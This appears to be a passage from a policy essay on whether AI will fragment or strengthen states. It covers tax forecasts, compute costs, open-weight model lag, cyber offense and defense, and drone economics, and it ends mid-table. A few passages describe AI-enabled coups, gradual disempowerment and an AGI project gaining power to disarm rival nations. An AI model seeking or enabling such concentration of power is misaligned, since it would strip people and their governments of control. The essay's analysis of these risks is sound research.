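People predicted that computers would put income beyond the reach of tax collectors before today's AI existed. In *The Sovereign Individual*, Davidson and Rees-Mogg (1997) predicted that much of the world's commerce would move onto the internet, where governments could neither find nor tax it, and that nation-states would lose the revenue they needed to survive. Davidson was an American anti-tax activist who sold investment newsletters, and Rees-Mogg had edited *The Times* of London. Their book found a lasting audience among technology investors, and Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, wrote a preface to the 2020 edition.

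### A forecast built on costs

Davidson and Rees-Mogg start from Lane's observation that protection is a natural monopoly on land, because one armed group can protect a territory more cheaply than several that fight over it. The industrial age made this monopoly unusually profitable because steel mills, mines and ports could not move, and firms could deduct income tax from wages before paying them. Kleven and colleagues later gave a similar explanation of why modern states can tax so much.

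Microprocessors were supposed to change these costs. Small groups would be able to do damage that had once required an army, so organizing violence on a large scale would be less profitable. Encryption would let anyone hide money and contracts for almost nothing. People who earned their living online could choose where to live, and governments would have to compete for them as businesses compete for customers.

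In simplified form, if a government's services are worth V a year to a resident, and escaping its taxes would cost her m a year, the most it can charge her is

T = V + m

Someone who gets $20,000 worth of services a year and would lose $60,000 a year by leaving will put up with taxes of up to $80,000. If the internet cuts the cost of leaving to $5,000, the limit falls to $25,000. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected the cost of leaving to fall close to zero for anyone whose wealth was online.

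The Sovereign Individual compares the internet to the marches, medieval borderlands where two rival authorities overlapped and neither could dominate. People there seldom paid tax and could often choose whose law to obey. Andorra, between France and Spain, remained a march for seven centuries because it was cold, remote and poor. The book predicted that the internet would be a rich march, and so would draw wealth out of the territories around it.

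Many of the resulting predictions were specific. Governments' capacity to tax would fall by 50 to 70 percent, and income tax would become impossible to collect. By 2025 the online economy would have many millions of participants and no taxes. Hundreds of governments would compete for business, so a cartel to keep tax rates high would be "all but impossible." Power would pass to small jurisdictions, leagues of merchants and criminal gangs. Before that happened, desperate governments would seize property and even hold rich people to ransom.

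### Revenue and borders since 1997

The OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025) puts average tax revenue among its members, 38 mostly rich countries, at 33.0 percent of national output in 1999 and 34.1 percent in 2024, the highest on record. If taxing capacity had fallen as far as predicted, the average member would now collect between 10 and 16 percent. The mix of taxes has also hardly changed.

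| Average OECD revenue, as % of output | 2000 | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal income taxes | 8.5 | 7.2 | 8.2 |
| Corporate income taxes | 3.1 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| Social security contributions | 8.4 | 8.6 | 8.8 |
| Taxes on goods and services | 10.8 | 10.6 | 10.4 |
| All taxes | 32.9 | 31.5 | 33.7 |

Corporate tax revenue grew, although it should have been among the first to shrink because profits are easier to move across a border than people are. Competition between countries affected tax rates more than revenue. Most OECD governments had been cutting their rates on income and profits since the mid-1980s, and often made up the lost revenue by removing tax reliefs.

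Tax revenue fell as a share of output in some member countries, which the average does not show. Between 2000 and 2024, it fell from 28.3 to 25.6 percent in the United States and from 50.0 to 41.4 percent in Sweden. Ireland had the largest drop, from 30.8 to 21.7 percent, but much of that drop came from an exceptional jump in its measured output in 2015. Mexico collects the smallest share of any member, but its share rose from 10.9 to 18.3 percent.

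Few new countries have formed since 1997. The United Nations had 185 members that year and has had 193 since 2011, but five of the eight additions were existing countries, such as Switzerland. The other three, East Timor, Montenegro and South Sudan, were new, and none was a refuge for online wealth. In *Sovereign Nonsense*, a hostile review of the book, Weyl (2022) points out that it also predicted the breakup of Canada, Belgium and Italy. All three are intact, and the Italian party that was supposed to lead the north out of the country became a national party.

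### Bank secrecy and crypto

Total tax revenue could have held steady while the rich escaped taxes, if wage earners paid more. Weyl finds no sign of this in data since 2005 on 24 rich countries, where taxes and benefits reduce inequality about as much as they used to. But standard income surveys miss most hidden wealth. The EU Tax Observatory, a research group in Paris, estimates in its *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* that in 2013 households held wealth worth about a tenth of world output in tax havens and declared very little of it. Most of this wealth was hidden through bank secrecy, which needed no encryption.

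Governments then built something like the cartel that Davidson and Rees-Mogg had ruled out. A 2010 American law required foreign banks to report accounts held by Americans or lose 30 percent of many of the payments they received from the United States. Few banks could afford the loss. Other governments adapted the method, and in 2017 tax authorities began exchanging bank data automatically under a common standard. A bank asks each customer where she is resident for tax, then reports her balance and income every year to the tax authority in its own country, which passes the information to the tax authority in hers. More than a hundred jurisdictions take part.

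One of them is the Seychelles, which had a law protecting anyone who invested $10 million from extradition. Davidson and Rees-Mogg had cited that law as proof that a cartel of governments would fail. The Seychelles repealed the law in 2000 and was among the first to exchange bank data. A cartel among hundreds of equal governments might well have failed, but a few large economies could shut uncooperative banks out of their markets.

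Bank reporting deters evasion the same way employers' wage reports do. In 1997 a tax authority was unlikely to learn of a secret Swiss account, but it is almost certain to learn of an account that the bank reports every year.

The Observatory estimates that by 2022 only about a quarter of offshore household wealth still escaped tax, although total offshore wealth had not shrunk relative to world output. These estimates are rough because nobody observes hidden wealth directly. The standard leaves out most real estate, and the United States collects more information from other countries than it sends them.

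Cryptocurrencies come closer to what the book describes, because two people can send them to each other without a bank. But most people buy and sell them through exchanges that know who their customers are. Under an OECD reporting framework, exchanges in the first group of countries began collecting data on customers' transactions in 2026, and tax authorities will start sharing it with each other in 2027. It is too early to know how much revenue this will bring in. People who hold their own coins and trade directly will remain harder to tax.

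Strong encryption also protects less than Davidson and Rees-Mogg supposed. Bitcoin's ledger is public, so once investigators connect an address to a person, they can follow the money. In 2022 American agents seized about 94,000 stolen bitcoins, then worth $3.6 billion, without having to break Bitcoin's cryptography, because they found the keys in a suspect's online storage.

### Where the wealth went

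Some of the book's predictions were right. Private digital money exists, many people can work for distant employers, and the online economy is enormous. Davidson and Rees-Mogg also expected angry resistance to a mobile elite, especially from people of middling skill in rich countries, which describes much of politics since 2016 fairly well. Weyl correctly notes that most of the technological ideas were already in circulation and that the book's "digital gold" was a claim on real gold bars, unlike Bitcoin. But predicting private digital money at all in 1997 deserves more credit than he gives it.

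Their worst mistake may have been about companies. They expected the internet to break up large firms along with large states, and cited conglomerates such as AT&T that were already splitting. Instead, a few giant platforms came to handle much of online commerce. Platforms record every sale, so moving trade online gave governments new third parties to get information from. Since 2023, the European Union has required platforms to report what their sellers earn.

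Gane and Burrows (2026), in *Sociology and the Politics of AI*, argue that AI has followed the same course. They credit *The Sovereign Individual* with anticipating automated contracts, personalized news and software agents that replace steady jobs. But AI arrived tied to concentrated private ownership and government purchasing. Their main example is Palantir, a data-analysis company that Thiel co-founded. It has a contract with Britain's National Health Service, initially valued at £330 million, and a $30 million contract to build a system for American immigration enforcement. In his preface to *The Sovereign Individual*, Thiel calls AI communist and crypto libertarian, yet he has made a lot of money from AI.

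Gane and Burrows think the investors who admire the book want to escape democratic control over government but don't object to having government as a customer. They argue that once an agency has built its work around a company's software, oversight comes too late to be effective. They trace shared ideas and do not claim to show that the book caused any of this. The contracts suggest that selling to the state has been a better business than escaping it. They don't show whether the state or its supplier has more power over the other, because governments have long bought weapons from private makers without losing control of their armies. The balance of power depends on whether the health service could change suppliers at a bearable cost.

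### Government as a question of transaction costs

The Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a series of essays by Samuel Hammond, also predicts fragmentation, but from a different theory of why governments are as large as they are. Hammond borrows the theory from the economist Ronald Coase, who asked why companies exist when people could contract with one another. Coase's answer was transaction costs, such as the cost of finding a supplier, agreeing on terms and checking the work. Where these are high, it is cheaper to hire staff and give them orders. In the same way, a factory could in principle bargain with every neighbor over its smoke, but it is cheaper for a government to tax the pollution.

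AI could make private contracts cheaper, which would tend to shrink government, and make officials cheaper to supervise, which would tend to enlarge it. Suppose a government spends $10 million a year supervising its food inspectors, and arranging the same protection through private contracts would cost $15 million. If AI cuts the cost of supervision to $4 million and the cost of contracting to $3 million, private inspection becomes cheaper. If contracting falls only to $8 million, the government keeps the job and can afford to take on others.

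For historical evidence, Hammond cites a study by Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso of supervision in the American federal bureaucracy between 1817 and 1905. As railroads and telegraph lines reached new places, politicians could monitor distant officials more closely, and the bureaucracy grew. Where monitoring was expensive, the bureaucracy stayed small and relied on personal trust. Taken alone, this evidence suggests that AI will enlarge the state.

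Hammond expects the opposite in liberal democracies because private organizations adopt technology faster and face fewer legal limits. If AI produced a near-perfect lie detector, the American constitution would still protect suspects from self-incrimination, but a private club could make the test a condition of entry. Hammond compares AI to cheap glasses that let people see through walls and clothes. People might give up on privacy, line their walls with lead, or ask the government to police the glasses. They could not agree to leave the glasses unused, since each person gains by having a pair whatever the others do. He thinks many shared spaces would become like airports, which search everyone who enters.

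Hammond's third essay turns this into a dated scenario for a United States that barely reforms. Between 2032 and 2035, tax revenue falls as income shifts from labor to capital and AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit. AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, and people turn to private arbitration. In the later 2030s, neighborhoods buy drones and run their own surveillance. After 2040, cities reincorporate as company towns. Countries divide into police states, failed states and open societies with strong digital governments, and strong states then conquer their failed neighbors.

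Unlike enthusiasts for small, voluntary "network states," Hammond argues that such places would have to merge or form alliances to avoid conquest, much as Europe's principalities did. The fragmentation he describes would therefore be unstable. It also depends on governments moving slowly, which has more to do with politics than with AI.

His favorite small-scale example is also less clear than he suggests. Taxis fell from about 90 to about 10 percent of trips in markets such as New York within five years as people switched to Uber and Lyft. But New York kept its power to make rules. In 2018 it capped the number of ride-hailing cars and set minimum pay for their drivers.

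### A narrow corridor

In the later *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) consider how the state could become too strong or too weak. They draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where state and society are about equally powerful. A state that grows too strong becomes a "despotic Leviathan" that suppresses society, while one that is too weak becomes an "absent Leviathan" that cannot keep order or protect anyone's rights. State and society both keep trying to gain power, so a free society has to keep adjusting. Bullock and colleagues ask what would happen to this balance if AI performed at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

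AI could lead to despotism by making surveillance cheap. A camera network needs people to watch it, so police mostly review footage after a crime. An AI model could watch every feed all the time, and governments could then punish small offenses that they now ignore. Many laws rest on the assumption that such offenses will usually go unpunished. In 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla change its self-driving software because it let cars roll slowly through stop signs, as human drivers often do at empty junctions. The software made every such violation visible, and the regulator demanded stricter obedience than most people would accept for themselves.

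Bullock and colleagues separately consider how replacing officials with AI could affect individual decisions, the structure of agencies and the influence of voters. AI could decide a benefit claim faster and more consistently than a clerk, but nobody can punish it for a bad decision, and a single model that serves many agencies could repeat the same error in all of them. Agencies might need few staff, which would leave control with whoever directs the software. Citizens might have AI proxies that know their views and vote on their behalf. That could give people more influence, unless someone tampers with the proxies or people stop paying attention to politics.

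An absent state could begin to emerge if AI spreads faster among citizens, companies and criminals than among governments. People could use it to invent identities, build financial structures that no auditor can follow, or coordinate an insurgency. Billions of AI agents acting for their owners could also produce more activity than officials can track. Bullock and colleagues call the result a "legibility arms race" between those who want to see and those who want to hide.

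To stay in the corridor, they recommend encryption and other tools that let people prove one fact without revealing the rest, human oversight of automated agencies, and local experiments before national ones. They accept that authorities will sometimes need to bypass privacy protections, under strict conditions.

The argument is conceptual and includes no odds for either outcome, so almost any news about AI and government would seem to fit it. The corridor image may also mislead, because a state can be both despotic and absent. China's government in the 1780s could crush most rebellions but collected very little tax. A future government might likewise track an ordinary worker's every movement but fail to find the income of a billionaire with good advisers.

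### Five predictions about AI

These writers and others disagree mainly about who will benefit most from cheaper organization, monitoring and labor. Their predictions are easier to test if the writers specify what we should observe.

| Prediction | Mechanism | What we would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Fragmentation | Small groups gain cheap organization, defense and secrecy, while governments adopt AI late | Falling tax revenue, successful secessions, districts that officials cannot enter |
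| A stronger, more intrusive state | Watching citizens and supervising officials becomes cheap | Steady or rising revenue with fewer staff, routine punishment of minor offenses, fewer protests |
| Displacement by firms | A few companies own the models and chips that everyone else depends on | Governments that cannot change suppliers or enforce rules against them, private courts and security in general use |
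| A state that no longer needs its people | Machines do most of the work and fighting | Steady revenue with a falling share from wages, smaller armies, less attention to voters |
| Slow change | Old systems, rules and habits delay adoption | Revenue, borders and policing that stay within their past range for decades |

Several of these outcomes could happen together. A company might run the surveillance that makes a state more intrusive, and a rich state might become more intrusive while a poor one fragments. Falling revenue alone would not show whether a state was fragmenting or being displaced by firms, a possibility that the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra has explored. Telling the two apart would require knowing whether many small groups or a few large companies had taken over the government's work.

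The prediction that a state could survive without needing its people is central to research on gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as machines replace workers, soldiers and officials. In an AI-enabled coup, that loss would be sudden, because a small group would use machines in place of people who might refuse orders. Tax data so far suggest that states still depend on workers. The OECD (2025) attributes the record revenue of 2024 mainly to higher receipts from taxes on labor. Personal income taxes and social security contributions, which fall mostly on wages, brought in about 49 percent of the average member's revenue in 2023. If machines were replacing taxpayers, that share should fall even if total revenue did not.

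The failure of the 1997 forecast is a reason to doubt predictions that overlook how governments will respond. Davidson and Rees-Mogg expected states to react with threats and confiscation, and missed the more routine response of sending forms to banks. But the failure is only weak evidence that AI will leave states as they are. The internet made it cheaper to move information but left most of the work to people, whereas AI can also do the work, including that of accountants who hide income and officials who look for it.

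Slow change remains plausible even if AI improves quickly. Bullock and colleagues describe a government that used a machine-learning model to find companies set up for tax fraud. Inspectors confirmed that firms it flagged did not exist, but the tax department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear procedure for acting on the results.

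## Is powerful AI cheap to obtain, or does it reward the biggest spender?

People who predict that AI will fragment the state usually assume that small groups can get hold of it, while those who predict a stronger state assume that more money buys better AI. Both assumptions can be true, because the price of any fixed level of AI ability falls quickly while the cost of building a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, keeps rising.

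### Falling prices and rising bills

In 2017, training a program to classify photographs with 93 percent accuracy cost more than $1,000. By 2021 it cost $5, a fall of almost three-quarters a year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) describe two effects of better chips and algorithms. More people can reach a given level of performance (the access effect), and anyone with a fixed budget can reach a higher level than before (the performance effect). A large spender can therefore stay ahead even as others gain the abilities it had earlier.

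Finished models are also getting cheaper to use. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, compared the cost of hacking tasks that both models in a pair could solve reliably. Claude Opus 4.6, which people can use only through its American developer, Anthropic, cost $15.17 a task. GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model released four months later, cost $6.12. In another pair, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost 28 cents. But V4-Pro did worse than an older, weaker Claude model on a long simulated attack, so a low price per task doesn't mean a model can handle a long job.

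Training the most advanced AI models is getting more expensive. *Trends in AI*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the compute (processing power) used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. AI chips have delivered about 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023, which would slow the growth in training costs to about 3.4 times a year (5 ÷ 1.49), close to Epoch's own estimate of 3.5.

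Records of individual training runs suggest slower growth. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg uses Epoch's database to estimate that the most expensive run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as GPT-4 did in 2023. That is roughly a doubling each year. Developers publish little about their largest models, so the database may be missing the most expensive runs.

Training is also only part of the cost of competing. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that spending was for running models for customers.

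### How far behind is a smaller spender?

Suppose a leader spends k times as much on training as a follower, both budgets grow by a factor h each year, and each dollar buys g times as much effective training as it did the year before. If both have access to the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

lag = ln k / ln(g · h) years

The table uses h = 3.5 and g = 4, which is roughly how fast the photograph classifier became cheaper. Language models may differ.

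| Leader's budget as a multiple of the follower's | Lag |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 months |
| 14 | 12 months |
| 100 | 21 months |
| 10,000 | 42 months |

A follower that spends a hundredth as much as the leader stays less than two years behind, provided its budget grows as fast as the leader's. If its budget stays flat, it falls nearly six months further behind every year.

However, a rebel group or a small country's interior ministry can download an open-weight model instead of training its own. How far it lags behind the best models then depends on the budget of whoever trained the one it downloaded. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. On cyber tasks, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives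 a lag of six to seven months for October.

A single test can make the gap look smaller than it is. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai announced in August 2026, beat two leading American models at finding known security flaws. Z.ai had trained it specifically for this kind of work. Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months for the same model on a broader set of cyber tests.

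Small groups depend on a few developers willing to give their models away. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, and it or others could hold back later models for longer. But once a developer has published a model, it can't withdraw the copies or stop people from removing the safeguards.

### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation may partly explain why the lag is so short. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. The developer can then skip much of the costly trial and error that went into the stronger model.

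In 2025, DeepSeek reported training two copies of a mid-sized open model. The copy trained by trial and error scored 47 percent on a hard mathematics contest. The other was trained on about 800,000 examples, most of them from DeepSeek's own larger R1 model, and scored 72.6 percent.

Distillation alone rarely takes a model past the one it learns from, and the developer doing it needs access to the stronger model. The company that owns the stronger model can make distillation harder by hiding the model's reasoning or blocking suspicious accounts. It can also keep its best model private, but then it loses sales. Outsiders can't easily tell how much of a follower's progress comes from distillation, because good engineers and published research could produce similar results.

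### Who has the chips

Chip supply favors the leaders. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of the largest AI data centers in China. They used satellite images of its cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and from that how much power the chips could use. Blurred fans in the images helped show which buildings were running. Using estimates of Huawei's chip sales as well, they concluded that Horinger had about 113,000 Huawei chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Their 90 percent range is 36,000 to 141,000.

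Colossus 2, SpaceX's data center in Tennessee, has about 14 times that capacity by their estimate. Epoch AI elsewhere puts it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would be more than 18 times as much. The gap between the largest sites may widen. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Chinese site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, and Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to have 3.7 million by then.

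A country can spread its chips over many sites, so chip production is a better guide to national capacity than the size of any one site. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly 4% as much total compute as Nvidia. A shortage of fast memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, and Epoch AI expects each chip's weaker performance to matter more by 2028.

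Much of this gap comes from American export controls, which could change. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million Nvidia H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than its own factories could supply until at least 2028 or 2029.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China 15 percent, while Britain, Germany and Japan played marginal roles. Governments that can't or won't buy American chips have few alternatives, because Huawei has put off selling its own abroad (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). They can rent computing power from a foreign company, but that company could cut them off.

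Chinese developers have nevertheless stayed within months of the American frontier with far fewer chips, so a fourteenfold lead in compute doesn't make a model fourteen times better. It does let the owner run about fourteen times as many copies of the same model, which could be used to look for security flaws or plan supply routes.

### When an old model is good enough

A six-month-old model may cost almost nothing and still be of little use against an opponent with a newer one. If a software company uses the newest model to find and fix flaws in its software, an attacker who later downloads an equally good model will find few of those flaws left. AISI describes the lag before such models are openly available as preparation time for defenders. An earlier open release shortens that time, but making the attacker's model free doesn't.

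The lag matters less for tasks that require only a certain level of ability. As Pilz and colleagues note, programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so the best one has hardly any advantage over a cheap one. Forging a receipt also requires only enough skill to fool one clerk.

A newer model may also be little help to the defender if the defense itself is slow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that biological attack is currently easier than defense and that AI may widen the gap. A government could design a vaccine with a better model than the attacker's and still need months to make and distribute it.

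### What happens when both sides invest more

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask whether attackers or defenders gain when both put in more effort. In their model of software security, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them, and the defender finds and fixes D. If neither search affects the other, the average number of flaws that only the attacker knows is

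S = A · (N − D) / N

as long as A and D are no larger than N. For a program with 100 flaws, this gives the following results.

| Flaws the defender finds | Left for an attacker who finds as many | Left for an attacker who finds a tenth as many |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

At low levels of effort, the attacker and defender mostly find different flaws, so the attacker gains as both search harder. At high levels, the defender has found nearly all the flaws, and the attacker has few left to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in ground invasions, where a half-built wall is nearly useless because an army can go around it.

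The result complicates the idea of money sensitivity because the advantage of outspending an opponent can depend on the size of the budgets as well as their ratio. In Gennaioli and Voth's formula, outspending an opponent ten to one gives the same advantage at any budget. In the table, a defender with ten times the attacker's effort who has found 90 of the 100 flaws still leaves about one open to the attacker. Since one flaw may be all an attacker needs, the defender is safe only after finding all 100.

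Some defenses never reach that point. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of hitting. About 9 percent of the missiles get through, which means roughly one in an attack of 10 missiles but 90 in an attack of 1,000. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could ever have enough interceptors in the air to stop every missile, because the interceptors would get in one another's way.

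The software model also assumes that nobody adds new flaws and that each side's discoveries are independent of the other's. AI could break both assumptions. Programmers who use it may write more code and so create more flaws, which helps attackers. But if both sides search with similar AI models, they may find the same flaws, which helps defenders.

### Mythos and the patching race

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing to give defenders a head start, providing the model to selected organizations so they could secure their software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the American think tank IAPS, describes this as a "differential access program" limited to a few major technology companies.

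AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* confirmed that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in multi-stage attacks. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and concluded that the model's ability to turn flaws into working attacks was about seven months ahead of the trend. The improvement in finding flaws was less clear, because Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search. Skeptics noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and that its release had caused no catastrophe.

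Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. In *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mozilla credits more capable models and better techniques for using them. Until then, the industry had tried to make attacks so expensive that only organizations with almost unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now argues in *The zero-days are numbered* that defenders can win "decisively." If so, Firefox would be near the bottom row of the table, but the number of bugs fixed doesn't show how many are left.

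A security fix protects only the people who install it, and it can put everyone else in more danger because attackers can study the change to find the flaw. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos Preview built working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had done the same for six Firefox releases at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet sent to users. Building attacks of this kind already costs very little and doesn't require the newest model.

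Cheaper attacks burden some firms more than others. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Many firms got away with poor security because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. If an attack costs $5,000 in skilled labor and has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $20,000, it loses money on average. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500, so firms that weren't worth attacking before become targets.

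Small states often resemble these firms, with old systems, few specialists and little money to fix either problem. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes a critic of open-weight releases who says a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week but a hospital can't. But open models can also help poorer defenders. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach.

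Speed may matter even more than the number of attacks. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) compares how quickly defenders detect an intruder with how quickly the intruder gets past each layer of defense. In a simple version of the idea, an intruder has a chance of e^(−n·s) of getting through undetected, where n is the number of layers and s is the defenders' speed advantage. With ten layers and s = 1, about one attempt in 22,000 succeeds. If s falls to 0.7, about one in 1,100 does, which helps attackers as much as making 20 times as many attempts. Defenders can also slow an intruder down, for example by requiring a person to approve large transfers.

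Epoch AI and the polling company Ipsos surveyed US adults in June and September 2026, after Anthropic had publicly released a Mythos-class model, and found no detectable increase in reported cyber incidents. Three months is a short time, and a survey of individuals would miss most attacks on firms and governments.

### Could a lead compound?

The leader's advantage could grow much larger if AI speeds up AI research. Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do virtually any mental work a person can. The AGI might improve its successors so quickly that the project could disarm other countries or stop them from building their own AGI. The project would then be a world government in practice, even if its founders had not intended that.

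The argument works only if progress is very fast, lasts a long time and depends little on outsiders. Other countries could also threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment, and a company's own government could seize the project. Forethought calls the note a work in progress and gives no probability for this outcome.

A country might also pull ahead without coercing anyone. When two economies grow at the same constant rate, their relative sizes stay the same. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers what would happen if growth kept accelerating. Suppose an economy's size is 1/t when it is t years from the date at which its size would become infinite, and two identical countries follow this path one year apart. The leader is 10 percent larger when it is ten years from that date, twice as large at one year, and 11 times as large at about five weeks. It would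 produce 99 percent of their combined output only within the last four days. Real economies would run short of land, energy or materials before then. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow everyone else, but only if it tried hard to.

The lag of open-weight models shows no clear sign of compounding, but the gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. The highest score on Epoch AI's index of model ability rose by 6 points a year until developers began training models to reason step by step, and by 14 points a year afterward. A six-month lag therefore went from 3 points to 7. The lag itself could also grow if a leader stopped selling access to its best model and used it only for its own research, since rivals could then no longer distill that model.

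### Which way does money sensitivity move?

For at least the next few years, AI will probably make the outcome of conflict between large states depend more on money. The side with more chips can run more AI agents and usually has newer models. This resembles the period after 1650, when richer European powers won more of their battles, although the advantage now also depends on access to chips.

AI lowers the cost of attacking poorly defended targets. If an attack costs $1,000, a government that outspends the attacker a thousandfold may still fail to stop it if its offices haven't installed last month's updates. The attacker's advantage could last as long as the old systems stay in use, which may be many years in hospitals and town halls. Most such attacks steal money or interrupt services, though, and being able to shut down a tax office for a week doesn't enable an attacker to collect taxes.

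Money may matter less in the long run if developers can find nearly all the flaws in common software, because a richer attacker would then gain little by searching harder. Small states would benefit most, since a browser maker pays once to fix a flaw and every country can install the update for free, whereas each early modern ruler had to pay for his own fortresses. But few outsiders will check software that a small state built for itself, such as its land registry. The state would have to find the flaws in that software on its own or let a foreign company's model look for them.

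## Do cheap drones weaken the state's hold on force?

Small armed drones challenge the state more directly than hacking does, because they can kill its soldiers and officials. Until about a decade ago, a precise air strike required aircraft, trained crews and bases, which almost no non-state armed group could afford. Some attack drones now cost about as much as a bicycle, the price Orwell imagined for a cheap atomic bomb, but each can only wreck a vehicle or kill a few people.

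### What a drone costs

The most common type in Ukraine is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, usually a small quadcopter with an explosive charge. Its pilot watches video from an onboard camera and steers it into the target. Just Security puts the price at $300 to $400 and Ukraine's output at about 3 million in 2025, up from a few thousand in 2022. *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, 2026) reports that more than 160 Ukrainian companies make FPV drones and could build over 8 million a year.

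The Ukrainian General Staff estimated that Russia planned to make more than 7 million FPV drones in 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Russia plans millions of FPV drones* (2026). Governments at war have reasons to exaggerate such figures, and actual output may fall short of capacity. Ukraine's target for 2026 was just over 7 million drones of all kinds, Wall reported in April in *Ukraine Eyes Drone Production Topping 7 Million Units* (2026).

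The entry price is therefore a few hundred dollars, but a long campaign costs far more. The Polish research institute OSW (2025) estimates that a single Ukrainian brigade needs about 2,500 FPV drones a month. At $400 each, those drones cost $1 million a month, excluding pilots' pay. Ukraine's 2025 budget included about $18.5 billion for domestically made drones, and parliament added about $5 billion in July.

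Flying an FPV drone also takes practice, and jamming can cut its radio link just before impact. A drone with machine vision can lock onto a target and steer itself over the last stretch. Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026) reports that such guidance made Ukraine's interceptor drones, which chase and destroy other drones, much more effective and easier to operate.

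In March 2026, however, a commander in one of Ukraine's best interceptor units said his pilots still flew mostly by hand. "AI features are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working," he said in Air Force Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air defense economics in Ukraine’s favor* (2026). Ukraine has also found pilots without relying on AI. DroneXL's *Ukraine is scaling up interceptor drones* (2026) describes a neurologist and a graphic designer learning to fly interceptors at a range near Kyiv.

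AI can also teach people to use drones as weapons. Analysts in ADF Magazine's *Drone Terror Rising* (2026) say African militants already learn from YouTube and Instagram videos of the war in Ukraine, and one expects AI to make arming a store-bought drone even easier. That forecast is plausible because AI models can answer questions that a video can't.

### Stopping a $35,000 drone

The Shahed, an Iranian design that Russia builds as the Geran-2, is larger and can carry 40 kilograms of explosive 2,000 kilometers. *Calculating the Cost-Effectiveness of Russia's Drone Strikes*, from the American think tank CSIS, uses an estimate of $35,000 per drone. Other estimates are higher. *Iran's Shahed-136 One-Way Attack Drone* (Reed, 2026) puts Russia's unit price at about $70,000 in 2025, down from $200,000 in 2022.

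A Patriot missile, which can shoot one down, costs over $3 million, or about 85 times as much as a $35,000 Shahed. Ukraine's interceptor drones cost $3,000 to $5,000, and the government says they succeed more than 60 percent of the time. If each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability s, the average cost of stopping one drone is

cost per drone stopped = k / s

At $4,000 per interceptor and a 60 percent success rate, stopping a drone costs about $6,700, a fifth of what the Shahed cost. But Air Force Times also reports that interceptors flew about 6,300 missions in February 2026 and destroyed just over 1,500 drones of various types, or one for every 4.2 missions. If every mission used up an interceptor, stopping each drone would cost $16,800. The true figure is probably in between, since an interceptor that finds no target may be able to return.

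About a third of the drones in Russia's mass attacks are foam-and-plywood decoys. A defender who can't identify the decoys has to stop three drones for every two real ones.

| Method | Cost per drone stopped | Cost per real Shahed, with decoys |
|---|---|---|
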